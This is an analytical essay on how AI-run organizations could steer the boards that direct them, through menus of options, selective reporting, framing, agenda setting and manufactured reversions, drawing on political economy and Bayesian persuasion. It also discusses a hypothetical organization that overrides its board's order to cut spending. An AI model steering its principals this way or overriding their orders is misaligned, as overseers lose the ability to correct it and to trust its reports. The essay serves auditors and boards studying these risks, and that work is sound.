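# Principals whose preferences are shaped by the AI-run organization they direct

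## Why might a principal's approval not show that the organization is faithful?

An AI-run organization is a firm, agency or military body in which AI systems do most of the analysis, drafting, management and execution, under human principals. A principal is a person or body entitled to direct an organization, such as a board, a minister or a commander. Economists and political scientists have long studied how principals relate to those who act for them, which they call the principal-agent problem. An agent may have aims of its own, and the principal needs some way to find out whether it does.

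A principal who approves what the organization does or proposes is relying on a briefing from the organization itself. The organization drafts the options, chooses the figures and writes the summary that a busy board member actually reads. Human staffs do this too, but in an AI-run organization few people remain inside who might tell the principal something different. Even a long run of approvals may therefore partly reflect the organization's influence on the principal, and not only its faithfulness.

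Judging whether an organization is faithful, that is, whether it still does what its principals want, requires a baseline to compare its actions against. Drift is a growing gap between its actions and that baseline. Most people would use the principal's present wishes as the baseline without noticing that they had chosen one.

### A board that changed its mind

Suppose a human board directs an AI-run charity that builds clinics. The board wants to spend 40 million on expansion, but the organization favours 80 million in its plans. Over the next two years the board meets, reads its papers and asks questions, and then sincerely approves a figure near 80 million.

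The principals may have changed their minds because they learned something. The early clinics filled within weeks, building costs came in low, and the risk that had made them cautious turned out to be small. Or the organization may have steered them by giving them papers that never included a modest plan or discussed the shortage of nurses at length. The vote and the minutes would look the same in both cases, and the principals would be sincere in both, since people who change their minds under influence are not pretending.

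Suppose the board meets every six months and each time moves its figure halfway toward the organization's 80. The organization is perfectly obedient and spends exactly what the board approves.

| | Board wants and approves | Organization spends | Gap from the board's present wish | Gap from its first wish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months | 60 | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| 12 months | 70 | 70 | 0 | 30 |
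| 18 months | 75 | 75 | 0 | 35 |
| 24 months | 77.5 | 77.5 | 0 | 37.5 |

The organization has not drifted at all when measured against the board's present wishes. If its plans favoured 200 instead of 80, the board would approve 120, 160, 180 and then 190, and the measured drift would again be zero at every meeting. In general, the board's wish after *t* meetings is *p* − (*p* − *w*₀)(1 − *k*)^*t*, where *w*₀ is the board's first wish, *p* is the figure in the organization's plans and *k* is the share of the remaining gap that the board closes each time. Spending equals that wish whatever *p* is. The test is circular because an organization that shapes the wishes it is judged by can change its conduct in any way and still pass.

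The last column does not solve this problem, because it shows the same gap of 37.5 after two years whether the organization steered the board or the board learned that clinics were a better use of money than it had thought.

An approval is evidence of faithfulness only if an unfaithful organization would have been less likely to get it. Suppose a faithful organization wins approval 95 times in 100, and an unfaithful one with no influence over its board wins it 30 times in 100. An observer who began at even odds should, after one approval, put the chance of faithfulness at 76%. If the unfaithful organization can shape the board's papers well enough to win approval 90 times in 100, an approval should raise the observer's estimate only to 51%. A refusal would still lower it to 33%. Influence therefore weakens approval as evidence faster than it weakens refusal.

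Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, the board in the table has achieved all its goals, but it is unclear how far it still sets them. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues argue that AI systems far short of superintelligence can interfere with how people set goals, for instance by lulling them into overestimating what their systems can do. A board that has read two years of confident staffing forecasts will ask for more clinics than one that has not.

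### Four routes of influence

The organization can bring the board to 80 by changing the options it offers, the information it provides, how it frames the choice, or what the board values. These methods affect the board's preferences in different ways.

The menu is the set of options a principal is given to choose from. Suppose a board would have chosen 40, but the paper it receives lists only 80, 110, and a freeze that would break signed building contracts. The board sensibly chooses 80. Its ranking of the possibilities has not changed, but the paper left out the option it ranks highest.

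The board may see every option and still choose wrongly if the information it receives is incomplete. Every sentence in the paper is true, but it reports long waiting lists at the proposed sites and leaves out that a third of the nursing posts at the existing clinics are empty. The board still values treating as many sick people as the money allows, but its preference about the budget has changed because it now believes that 80 will achieve this.

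A framing effect occurs when people choose differently because the same options are described differently. "The plan reaches nine districts in ten" and "the plan leaves one district in ten without a clinic" describe the same plan. Whether the wording changes the board's preference or only its choice depends on whether the board already had a preference. If it did, the wording distorted how the board expressed that preference. If the board formed its preference while answering (a constructed preference), there was no settled preference to distort.

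The deepest influence is on values. Over two years, the organization arranges site visits, passes on patients' stories and holds long planning conversations with board members. Members who cared most about the quality of care in the existing clinics come to care most about the number of villages reached. Even if they see every option and every figure, they still choose 80. Philosophers call one form of this an adaptive preference, meaning one that has shifted to fit the options a person has.

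An outsider can test for some of these influences by putting the missing plan back on the menu, or adding the nursing vacancies to the paper, and seeing whether the board moves back towards 40. They can also reword the plan and see whether the vote changes. No similar test shows whether the organization has changed the board's values, because the board would read the complete file and approve again, just as a board that had learned would. In practice the routes also overlap, because a menu that starts at 80 every year gradually makes 80 feel like the normal amount to spend.

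None of this requires an intention to manipulate. Somebody has to cut the list of options to a length that people can read, every summary omits something, and every description involves a choice of words. People also tend to grow attached to what they work on. Suppose the charity's engineers tune its drafting systems towards papers that pass the board without queries, which sounds like a reasonable measure of a good paper. Papers with awkward alternatives in them draw queries, so over time the systems produce fewer of them. An investigator looking for a motive to steer the board would find none. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), a New Statesman investigation of AI in the British government, describes large language models as products built to give answers that users will accept. That is a journalist's description, but developers do train such models partly on human ratings of their answers,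 which creates a real pressure towards answers that people like.

### Two uses of a baseline

An auditor who doubts that the board's present wishes are a good baseline can measure drift by comparing the charity's conduct with something other than this year's approval. But it would be dangerous for the charity itself to use the same doubt to decide which orders to obey.

In the third year the board reads a critical newspaper article and orders expansion back down to 40. The organization works from a theory of what the board would want if it were well informed and free of influence. It concludes that the article misled the board and that the board still really wants 80, so it keeps building. The organization is now using the same reasoning that made the board's approval weak evidence to justify ignoring the board's objection.

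If an auditor's doubt is mistaken, the board goes through an unnecessary inquiry, but if the organization acts on a mistaken doubt, it takes the charity away from the people entitled to direct it, and it does so by settling a dispute that is partly about its own influence. The organization should therefore obey an order to stop or cut back, however the board came to give it. This rule doesn't prevent the organization from steering the board, and an organization that faithfully obeys orders it has shaped still gets its 80. Measurement has to detect that steering, and the board, or someone it appoints, has to act on the results.

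Official language tends to conflate rules about obedience with measures of faithfulness. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants governments to agree on, and one of them begins by requiring that "AI does what we want". This is sound as a rule about obedience, but it is circular as a measure of faithfulness wherever AI systems influence what "we" want. The same guardrail requires that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, which a principal can hardly do if everything they know comes from the AI.

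### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions will stop tracking human wishes as AI replaces the people in them. It discusses economies, cultures and states, not single organizations. According to the paper, these systems now serve human wishes tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human labour and thought, which limits them to what people will go along with. For example, a tax office relies on most taxpayers complying, and the members of a security force can refuse an order. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

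When people no longer take part in a system, the implicit support that came from their participation disappears. Deliberate steering also weakens, because people who contribute less have less bargaining power. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans did. The damage then spreads to other systems, as when a company uses its economic power to obtain favourable regulation. Kulveit and colleagues draw a historical parallel with the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue and so has less need to listen to its citizens. By the end of the process, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, though elections may continue. Politicians may "ostensibly make the decisions" while relying on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

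No AI system has to plot for any of this to happen, and each one may be following its local instructions correctly throughout.

The argument applies directly to the clinic charity. In a charity with human staff, a regional manager who thinks 80 is reckless can tell a board member so over lunch, argue with a colleague in front of the board, or resign. AI systems doing the manager's job might do none of these. Keeping the charity faithful then depends more on the board's approval, just when that approval has become less independent.

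Kulveit and colleagues also acknowledge that many of these systems lack "external reference points" for judging alignment, and that culture shapes human preferences as well as reflecting them. They respond that one can still study how different cultural patterns affect human welfare. This is only partly helpful when the principal is a board. A welfare measure such as patients treated per million spent is useful, but it does not determine what the board is entitled to want, and a board may legitimately prefer fewer and better clinics.

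Their argument rests on incentives and historical analogy, without measurements of the process itself, and it has critics. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that reinforces the risk, when in fact societies notice what is happening to them, interpret it, organize and fight about it, and individuals push back against pressure (psychologists call this reactance). The objection is fair for forecasts about whole societies but weaker for a single board, because people rarely push back against pressure they have not felt, and a board that believes it changed its own mind feels none. Much then depends on how many rival charities, donors and reporters reach the board without going through the organization.

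### Who briefs leaders now

AI systems already prepare material for boards, commanders and ministers, though inside institutions that people still run.

In October 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, put an AI system called SKAI on its board. *First in the Region* (Samruk-Kazyna, 2025) describes SKAI as a "digital independent member" that has a vote and analyses regulatory documents and the board's own decisions since 2008. *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Samruk-Kazyna, 2025) reports that SKAI took part in its first meeting later that month, with the prime minister in the chair and the fund's nine-month results on the agenda. Both sources are the fund's own announcements. SKAI holds only one seat, and the fund is far from AI-run. But SKAI is part of the principal, whose wishes are supposed to be the baseline for judging whether the organization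 is faithful.

In a 2025 American military exercise called DASH-2, software and human staff each drew up menus of courses of action, which are plans for striking given targets with given aircraft and weapons. According to a general's figures reported by Breaking Defense (2025), the humans produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, though not all of the AI plans would have worked. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as the humans and that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. In the next experiment, DASH-3, 97% of the best system's plans were viable, compared with 48% of the human ones, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

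These are early experimental results, and people still chose the problems and would still give the orders. But 6,000 solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem, and no commander can weigh 300 plans in a battle, so someone or something has to pick the few that the commander sees. A viability score measures only whether a plan could be carried out, so it can't show whether those few include the plan the commander would have liked best.

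Governments have so far worried mostly about who writes the final text. Parliamentary answers collected in The Irish Times' *Government departments are using AI* (2026) show that Ireland's Department of Finance bars AI from generating memos for Government and allows it "only" as an aid. The Department of Transport lets AI produce first drafts of some official documents, which staff then review, edit and approve. The Department of Enterprise lists research and "supporting decision making" among AI's general uses. Rules about authorship keep a person responsible for the words, but using AI for research can still affect which facts and options reach the memo.

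Britain's technology secretary and AI minister do not use chatbots for ministerial business, a freedom of information request showed, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026). Their officials do use AI tools, including one called Consult. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives government figures showing that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector into themes in about two hours, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the result. People commissioned that work, checked it and wrote the policy, so this is far from an AI-run ministry. A government spokesperson told Tech.eu that ministers concentrate on steering such work and "making the final decisions". A minister who makes a final decision on material that someone else has sorted is endorsing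 it, and the value of that endorsement as evidence of faithful work depends on how much the sorting left out.

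## How much can an organization gain by choosing the options its principals see?

An organization's gain from leaving an option out depends largely on what happens if the principal says no. A board that wants to spend 40 million on clinics, but has to choose between 80 million and nothing, may well vote for 80. Political economists call whoever writes the proposal the agenda setter and the outcome of a refusal the reversion.

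### One proposal and a vote

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out the setter's power in the simplest case. They had in mind American school districts, where officials propose a budget and residents vote on it. The setter makes a single proposal, and voters choose between it and the reversion, the budget that takes effect if the proposal fails. Everyone knows the reversion. The setter also knows what the voters want and proposes the largest budget that will pass. A school superintendent may do this out of a sincere belief that schooling is worth the money rather than out of greed.

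In the clinic charity example, the board's ideal is 40 million, and it dislikes a plan more the further the plan lies from 40 in either direction. If a refusal leaves 10 million for finishing work already under way, the reversion is 30 below the ideal, so the board will accept anything up to 30 above it, which is 70. (The board is indifferent at exactly 70, and the model treats indifference as acceptance.) The organization would like 80, so it proposes 70, and the board accepts. If the reversion falls to 0, the board will accept anything up to 80, and the organization gets the full 80. In general, a board with ideal *w* and a reversion *r* below it accepts at most 2*w* − *r*.

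Each million cut from the reversion therefore adds a million to what the board will approve, until the board will approve the 80 million the organization wants. With a reversion of 40 million, the sole right to make proposals gains the organization nothing, because the board refuses anything higher, so control of the reversion matters as much as control of the proposal.

In the 1978 model, the law usually fixes the reversion and the setter cannot change it. An AI-run charity that negotiates its own leases can change it, for example by signing building contracts with heavy cancellation penalties in the spring, so that a refusal in the autumn would mean half-built clinics and a lawsuit. The charity also writes the paragraph of the board paper that describes what a refusal would mean. If the true reversion is 30, the board should accept no more than 50, but if it believes the reversion is 0,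 it will approve 80.

Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more money voters will approve for the new one, and if the old bridge is bad enough, a budget will pass even though every voter would prefer a smaller one. They applied the same reasoning to zero-base budgeting, a reform then before the US Congress under which agencies would periodically justify their spending from nothing. The reform might raise the approved budget for a programme that legislators could not bear to lose, because rejecting the proposed budget would leave the programme with no money.

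### Oregon's school budgets

Oregon offered a good test because state law set each school district's reversion by a formula that started with the district's 1916 tax base and added 6% a year. The reversion therefore had little to do with what current residents wanted. In many districts it was too low to run the schools, and some districts that failed to pass a budget closed their schools for months.

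Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, analysed 111 Oregon districts that voted on school budgets in 1971, allowing for family income, the local tax cost of schooling and the number of pupils per family. They estimated that schools needed about $211 per pupil to stay open. Where the reversion (the budget that applied if voters rejected the proposal) fell just below that level, officials proposed an estimated 14.3% more spending than where it fell just above. Given the standard error, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 25%.

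Voters also seem to have underestimated the reversion. Districts received state aid averaging $229 per pupil whether or not a budget passed, yet voters behaved almost as if the aid did not exist. Had they known about it, nearly all the districts would have been above the danger level. In many districts, officials had leverage because voters thought rejecting a budget would be worse than it actually would have been.

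The 14% gain estimated in Oregon is much smaller than the doubling in the clinic example, but it does not include the whole gain from writing the proposal. The estimate compares districts with worse and better reversions, and all of them had a setter.

Oregon changed the rule in 1987, and until 1990 a district whose voters rejected its budget could still spend at least as much as the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter?*, used the change to test the theory again. They found that with this safety net in place, officials had much less scope to win large budgets by threatening voters with the reversion. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between districts, because the rule changed while the state's institutions stayed broadly the same.

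Agenda setters do not decide everything. Stevens and Mason's *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* (1996) used Oregon votes from 1981 to 1986 and found that spending reflected both the middle voter's characteristics and the choices of boards and administrators. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 New York school districts in 1975–76 and found that large districts behaved more like budget maximizers, while small ones proposed roughly what the middle voter wanted. Perhaps residents of a small district can see more easily what a budget buys. If so, the principals of a large, complicated organization would probably be in a weaker position than those of a small one.

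### Three members and two issues

A setter can also steer a board that votes by majority even when the reversion isn't bad. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when a committee votes on two or more issues, a setter can usually lead it from any plan to any other through a series of majority votes.

Suppose the charity's board has three members and must set two budgets, one for expansion and one for existing clinics. Member A's ideal is 20 million for expansion and 50 million for existing clinics, B's is 55 and 45, and C's is 40 and 10. Each member prefers whichever plan is closer to their ideal, measured by straight-line distance on a graph of the two budgets. The board starts with a plan of 40 and 40, and the organization proposes three changes in turn.

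| Plan (expansion, existing clinics) | Distance from A's ideal | Distance from B's ideal | Distance from C's ideal | Who votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: 40, 40 | 22.4 | 15.8 | 30.0 | |
| First proposal: 20, 30 | 20.0 | 38.1 | 28.3 | A and C |
| Second proposal: 65, 10 | 60.2 | 36.4 | 25.0 | B and C |
| Third proposal: 80, 50 | 60.0 | 25.5 | 56.6 | A and B |

Every proposal wins two votes to one, and the organization ends with its 80 for expansion. All three members are further from their ideals than when they began. Nobody has misled them about any plan, and each has always voted for the option they prefer.

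The theorem requires at least two issues. On expansion alone, the three ideals are 20, 55 and 40, and a plan of 40 beats any rival in a majority vote, so the setter can't lead the board away from it. Every plan must also lose to some other plan, which is usual with two issues but not certain. The members must vote on each pair of plans without considering the next proposal, and the setter must know what they want and have enough votes to complete the sequence. A lone minister with a consistent ranking can't be trapped this way, because she ranks each plan she accepts above the last, though she can still face a bad reversion.

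Later theorists found that members' foresight limits a setter who must announce the whole sequence of proposals in advance, because A can see where the first vote leads and refuse. But Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, showed that this protection largely disappears if the setter can choose each proposal after seeing the last vote. Given enough rounds, their setter always gets its favourite outcome if, for every other outcome, there is some alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer. In the standard model of voting by distance, this condition almost always holds with three or more issues.

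In one of their examples, three far-sighted voters approve three proposals in a row and finish with an option that all three rank below the starting point. At each stage, a majority approves the proposal because it expects that refusing would lead to an outcome it likes even less. A setter with only one or two issues to work with can add others, including ones that everyone regards as settled. A charity that combined the expansion budget with staff pay and the location of its head office would have more ways to reach 80.

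### Winning without persuading

William Riker, another American political scientist, studied such moves and in the 1980s coined the word heresthetic for them. Heresthetic means winning by rearranging the situation so that people's existing wishes produce a different result, whereas rhetoric means winning by changing what people want. Its methods include setting the order of votes, voting against one's immediate preference to get a better final outcome, and adding or removing an issue to split the opposition.

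Suppose two of the three board members oppose spending 80, one because she distrusts rapid growth and the other because he wants money for maternity wards. The organization includes maternity wards in the larger plan and leaves them out of the smaller one. The second member changes his vote, and the larger plan passes by two to one. An auditor who interviewed the members before and after would find their opinions unchanged. Checks for persuasion would miss this, so an auditor also has to ask why the organization tied the wards to the larger budget.

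### Setters in the laboratory

Experiments confirm that agendas matter, though agenda setters usually gain less than the theory predicts. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reported that one could apparently control a group's decision through the agenda alone, within a range of circumstances whose limits were then unknown. In *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, Eavey and Miller (1983) gave one participant the sole right to make proposals to a voting group. That participant could bargain with the group but could not impose their own favorite option.

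Frechette, Kagel and Morelli (2003), in *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, tested a game in which one member proposes a division and needs partners' support. In theory, the proposer can keep a large share because partners who refuse can expect little from the next round. But partners turned down the small shares they were predicted to accept, and proposers had far less power than the theory implies.

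A charity's board would probably be less stubborn. In a division game, the players can see how much the proposer is keeping and can resent it. A board that is offered only 70 or 10 doesn't learn from its paper that the organization could have offered 40, so it has no comparable figure to resent. If members found out, they might well refuse on principle, as the laboratory partners did, and the organization would have to accept less.

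### Options a model will not recommend

An AI-run organization may also narrow the menu without planning to. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, studied the range of recommendations that a commercial language model can be made to give after its vendor has trained it towards values such as safety and honesty. He defines the set as all the mixes of recommendations within a limited statistical distance of the model's answers to a neutral question. A model with a stronger initial preference must shift further to reach even odds, by 0.51 on Park's scale if it starts by choosing one option 90% of the time and by 1.61 if it starts at 99%. Nobody outside the vendor can observe the limit, so Park tested whether pressure changed the answers.

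Park wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with two defensible options. One option fitted the values that vendors train for, and the other served an ordinary business aim. In one dilemma, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can keep producing while it monitors the levels or halt production to find the source. Park put each dilemma to the models neutrally and then with pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors, collecting 50 answers each time.

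OpenAI's gpt-5-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the value-consistent option in every neutral trial. Pressure reversed the majority recommendation in 15 of 60 cases for gpt-5-mini and 1 of 60 for Claude. Park also compared Meta's small open model Llama 3.1 before and after instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests and behave as its developer intends. Pressure reversed Llama's recommendation in 20 of 30 eligible cases before this training and 5 of 57 after it.

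In a second study, the two Llama versions ranked five groups by priority in eight company decisions, 50 times each. Before instruction training, the model put shareholders first in 69% of rankings and customers first in 8%. Afterwards, it put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%, though the rankings were about as lopsided as before.

Much of the rigidity is probably welcome, since few boards want an adviser that will drop food safety when shareholders complain. The untrained Llama also started close to 50/50 in the cases that counted, so small nudges were enough to reverse it. Park used short prompts and small models and supplied both options himself, so the study doesn't measure which options a model would omit if it wrote the list. It does show that a charity can acquire, along with its software, a ranking of patients, staff and donors that nobody there chose, and that asking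 the same system for a second opinion would not remove it.

### What the board can do about it

The most direct remedy is a right to amend. If the board can change 70 million to 40 million, it gets 40 million whatever the reversion is. In practice, though, someone has to turn the new figure into a plan with sites, staff and costs. If only the organization can do that, it can report that 40 million would buy two clinics in the wrong places, and the board will have trouble disputing this.

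Asking for more options helps the board only if one of them is closer to its ideal than those it already has. Ten more plans between 70 and 110 million would not improve its choice. The board does better to ask for a full plan at 40 million, and better still if it can get one from someone outside the organization.

The board can also set the reversion itself. Oregon's safety net set it at last year's budget, but such a rule preserves last year's mistakes. If the board once approved 70 under a reversion of 10, then 70 becomes the next reversion. The organization never has to propose less, and the board can't get back to 40 by rejecting proposals. A fixed reversion of 40 avoids this, unless the organization has already signed contracts that make 40 unworkable.

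The Oregon results suggest that voters gain little by repeatedly rejecting a budget. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, had extended their theory to a series of votes and expected a setter to lower the request each time. In Ladha and colleagues' sample, 42 of the 111 districts lost their first vote. Sixteen of them put the identical budget to voters again, three raised it slightly, and only 10 cut it by more than 2%. All 42 eventually passed a budget, four of them at the fourth attempt. Turnout tends to rise in later votes, and some residents may have switched to yes as school closures came nearer.

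Refusal works better when no deadline is approaching. Ali and colleagues point to earlier models in which voters can reopen a question indefinitely and the setter has much less power. A setter therefore has a reason to invent a deadline, and a board told that it must decide by Friday should find out who set that date.

### Reading a yes

An approval shows that the principal preferred the proposal to the reversion, or to the other items on the menu. How much this reveals about the principal's ideal depends on those alternatives. Under the assumptions of the clinic example, a board that approves *E* over a reversion of *r* has an ideal of at least (*E* + *r*)/2. If it approves 80, its ideal is at least 40 when refusal means 0, and at least 70 when refusal means 60.

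With a reversion of 0, the board would approve 40 from a faithful organization and 80 from an unfaithful one. An auditor therefore needs to know what the board believed would happen if it refused, whether that belief was correct, and which workable plans the board was never shown. Even then, the inference depends on the board's ideal not changing, and people's wishes can adapt to the options they are used to seeing.

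## Can selective reporting steer a principal who reasons correctly?

An organization can offer the board every option and still choose what the board learns about each one. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that this can influence even a decision maker who reasons correctly and knows exactly what the other side wants.

In their example, a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, while a prosecutor wants a conviction either way. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and he must by law report whatever he finds. He can still raise the number of convictions by choosing what to investigate.

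The judge starts with a prior, the probability she gives to guilt before hearing any evidence. She then applies Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to reach a posterior. Her possible posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to her prior, because if she expected the evidence to make her more confident of guilt on average, she should be more confident already. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that this is the only limit correct reasoning puts on the prosecutor, who can in principle produce any spread of posteriors with the right average.

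### One hundred clinic sites

Suppose the charity proposes 100 sites, of which 30 are sound, so the board's prior that any given site is sound is 0.3. The board considers approving an unsound site as bad as refusing a sound one, so it approves a site whenever its belief that the site is sound reaches 0.5. It refuses all 100 sites if it receives no report and approves the 30 sound ones if it receives a complete report.

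The organization wants every site approved. It adopts an appraisal that covers land, building costs and local demand, but not staffing. All 30 sound sites pass, and so do the 30 of the 70 unsound sites whose only fault is that no nurses will work there. The organization reports "favourable" on these 60 and "unfavourable" on the other 40.

The board knows all of this, including the proportions. When it reads "favourable", it correctly concludes that the site has an even chance of being sound, and it approves. (In the model, an undecided receiver does what the sender wants, but a very slightly stricter appraisal would remove the tie.) When it reads "unfavourable", it knows that the site is unsound. The posteriors average to the prior, as they must: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Although nobody has lied to the board, it approves 60 sites while knowing that only 30 are sound.

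The organization can't get more approvals than this. If it passed 31 unsound sites, the board would put the chance that a site with a favourable report is sound at 30/61, or about 49%, and would refuse every site. Failing a sound site would also be a mistake, because the organization would lose that approval and make a favourable report less convincing.

A faithful organization, which reports everything, gets approval for 30 sites in 100, while an unfaithful one gets approval for 60. If an outsider initially thinks the organization is equally likely to be either, seeing one approval should lower their estimate that it is faithful from 50% to about 33%, and seeing one refusal should raise it to about 64%.

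### The general solution

To find the most a sender can gain, draw a graph with the board's belief along the bottom and the organization's payoff up the side. In the clinic case the payoff is 0 until the belief reaches 0.5, where it jumps to 1. Now stretch a string tightly over the top of the graph from one end to the other. The string is the concave envelope, and its height above the prior is the best average payoff the organization can get. As a formula:

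V(μ₀) = max Σ τ(μ) v̂(μ), subject to Σ τ(μ) μ = μ₀

Here μ₀ is the prior, τ(μ) is how often the reports produce the belief μ, and v̂(μ) is the organization's payoff when the board holds that belief. In the clinic case the string rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the belief goes from 0 to 0.5, so its height at 0.3 is 0.6. With a prior of 0.45, the organization would win approval in 90 of 100 cases.

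Much of this power comes from the yes-or-no vote. Suppose the board could fund a site in part, giving 3 million at a belief of 0.3 and 5 million at 0.5, and the organization wanted as much money as possible. The graph would be a straight line, and the string would lie flat on it. Average funding would be 3 million a site whatever the organization reported, because beliefs must average 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow note more generally that the gain from persuasion may become very small as the number of possible actions grows.

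### What the board gains and loses

With no report, the board refuses every site and is right about 70 of them. The selective appraisal leaves that total unchanged, at 30 correct approvals and 40 correct refusals. It can't make the board do worse, because the board can always ignore it. But a complete report would have made the board right about all 100 sites, and the selective one gives it none of that improvement and benefits only the organization.

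The board also makes a different kind of mistake. Without a report, it would have passed over 30 good sites, whereas now it builds 30 clinics that nobody will staff. By assumption, the board considers these outcomes equally bad, but its donors may not.

### Does the organization have to commit itself?

In the model, the sender commits to a method of investigation before knowing the results and then reports them truthfully. Kamenica and Gentzkow give real examples that come close to this. American prosecutors must disclose evidence favourable to the accused, and researchers register the design of drug trials in advance.

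An AI-run charity may come closer than a human-run one, because software can apply the same appraisal to every site and the board can read the rules. This openness doesn't protect the board, which understood the appraisal perfectly and still approved 60 sites. Openness may even help the organization, since a board that suspected the organization of changing the rules from site to site would give less weight to a "favourable" appraisal.

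Full commitment isn't always necessary either. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome is the same if the sender may withhold results, provided the receiver knows which investigation the sender chose and can verify whatever is disclosed. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) describes a sender who repeats a test and discloses only the best result. Under certain conditions, this sender does as well as one who committed to a method. For example, suppose the charity can afford two reviews of each site. Sound sites always pass, and unsound ones pass each review 24% of the time. About three unsound sites in seven will then pass at least once, so showing the board only the better review gives the same 60 approvals. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) replaces the promise about disclosure with enforceable payment contracts, which give the sender a reason to disclose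 as intended.

An adviser whose claims nobody can check generally has less power than this. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication benefits the sender more than the one they model, so the sender can get at most 60 approvals. This limit holds only if the board reasons correctly from the right prior.

### Where the prior comes from

The board in the example knows that 30% of sites are sound. If it learned that figure from the organization, reasoning correctly protects it much less.

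*Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) models a sender who first changes the receiver's prior beliefs with a framing, then uses ordinary selective reporting. A framing is a message, such as an advertising slogan, that stays the same whatever the facts are.

Suppose a film about successful clinics raises the board's prior that a site is sound to 0.4, though still only 30 sites in 100 are sound. The organization can now report favourably on all the sound sites and two thirds of the unsound ones, and the board will approve them. It approves about 77 sites believing that half are sound, but only 39% are. It makes the right decision on about 53 sites, compared with 70 if it had kept its original prior and received no reports. The guarantee that reports can't hurt the board therefore fails, even though the board follows Bayes's rule correctly.

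Dütting and colleagues also found that an organization's task is easier if it controls both the framing and the reporting. When the reporting rule is fixed, a tiny error in predicting a framing's effect can greatly reduce the organization's payoff, and finding even a nearly optimal framing is computationally hard in general. When the organization can adjust both together, small errors do little harm and good solutions are easier to compute. In an advertising case study, they used language models to predict how customers would perceive a slogan and to search for better ones. They describe their test of the models' predictions as preliminary.

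A principal can have a mistaken prior that the organization did not cause. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) describes a result by Alonso and Câmara on senders and receivers who start with different beliefs. In a broad class of cases, the sender gains from providing some information even when the receiver is already mistaken in the direction the sender favors.

### A board that can inspect

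The receiver in the basic model reads every report, knows exactly what each one means and has no other source. Real boards have less time to read and interpret reports. A board that took "favourable" to mean "sound" would approve all 100 sites if the organization called them all favourable, and it would be right about 30 of them.

Kamenica describes work by Matyskova on receivers who can investigate further at a cost after reading the sender's report, as a board might. This option never helps the sender, but it can help or harm the receiver.

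The option to inspect helps the board in the clinic case. Suppose an inspection reveals the truth and costs the board a fifth as much as a wrong decision. The board would inspect a site it thought had a 0.5 chance of being sound, so the organization has to raise that probability to 0.8 to win approval without an inspection. The appraisal that best serves the organization now passes only 7.5 unsound sites per 100 proposed. The board decides correctly on 92.5 of the 100 and never has to pay for an inspection. This works only if the organization believes that the board can and will inspect, and if the organization doesn't control the inspector.

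### A board that sets its own terms

The standard model also has the organization (the sender) choose its appraisal first, after which the board (the receiver) can only respond. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Information Bargaining* that this gives the sender two advantages: it knows more, and it makes the first proposal. In a long relationship, the receiver can remove the second advantage by announcing its own decision rule first, or by ignoring all reports until it is satisfied with its share of the benefit.

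Suppose the board announces that it will approve a site only when the evidence makes the site much more likely than not to be sound. The organization then picks the appraisal that gets the most sites approved under that rule.

| Belief the board requires | Unsound sites reported as favourable | Approvals per 100 | Right decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 50 | 80 |
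| 0.75 | 10 | 40 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 33.3 | 96.7 |

The organization could retaliate by reporting nothing useful, but then it would win no approvals. The harder problem is getting the board to keep its word. If a site has an 80% chance of being sound and the rule requires 90%, the board will want to approve it anyway. If the organization expects the board to give in, it will return to the appraisal in the first row. It would help to write the standard into the charity's constitution, so that the board can't waive it at a single meeting.

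To bargain, the board also needs to know what the organization wants. Lin and colleagues expect receivers to bargain when they know the sender's aims and the sender can't ensure that it moves first. A board that believes its organization is faithful sees no reason to bargain.

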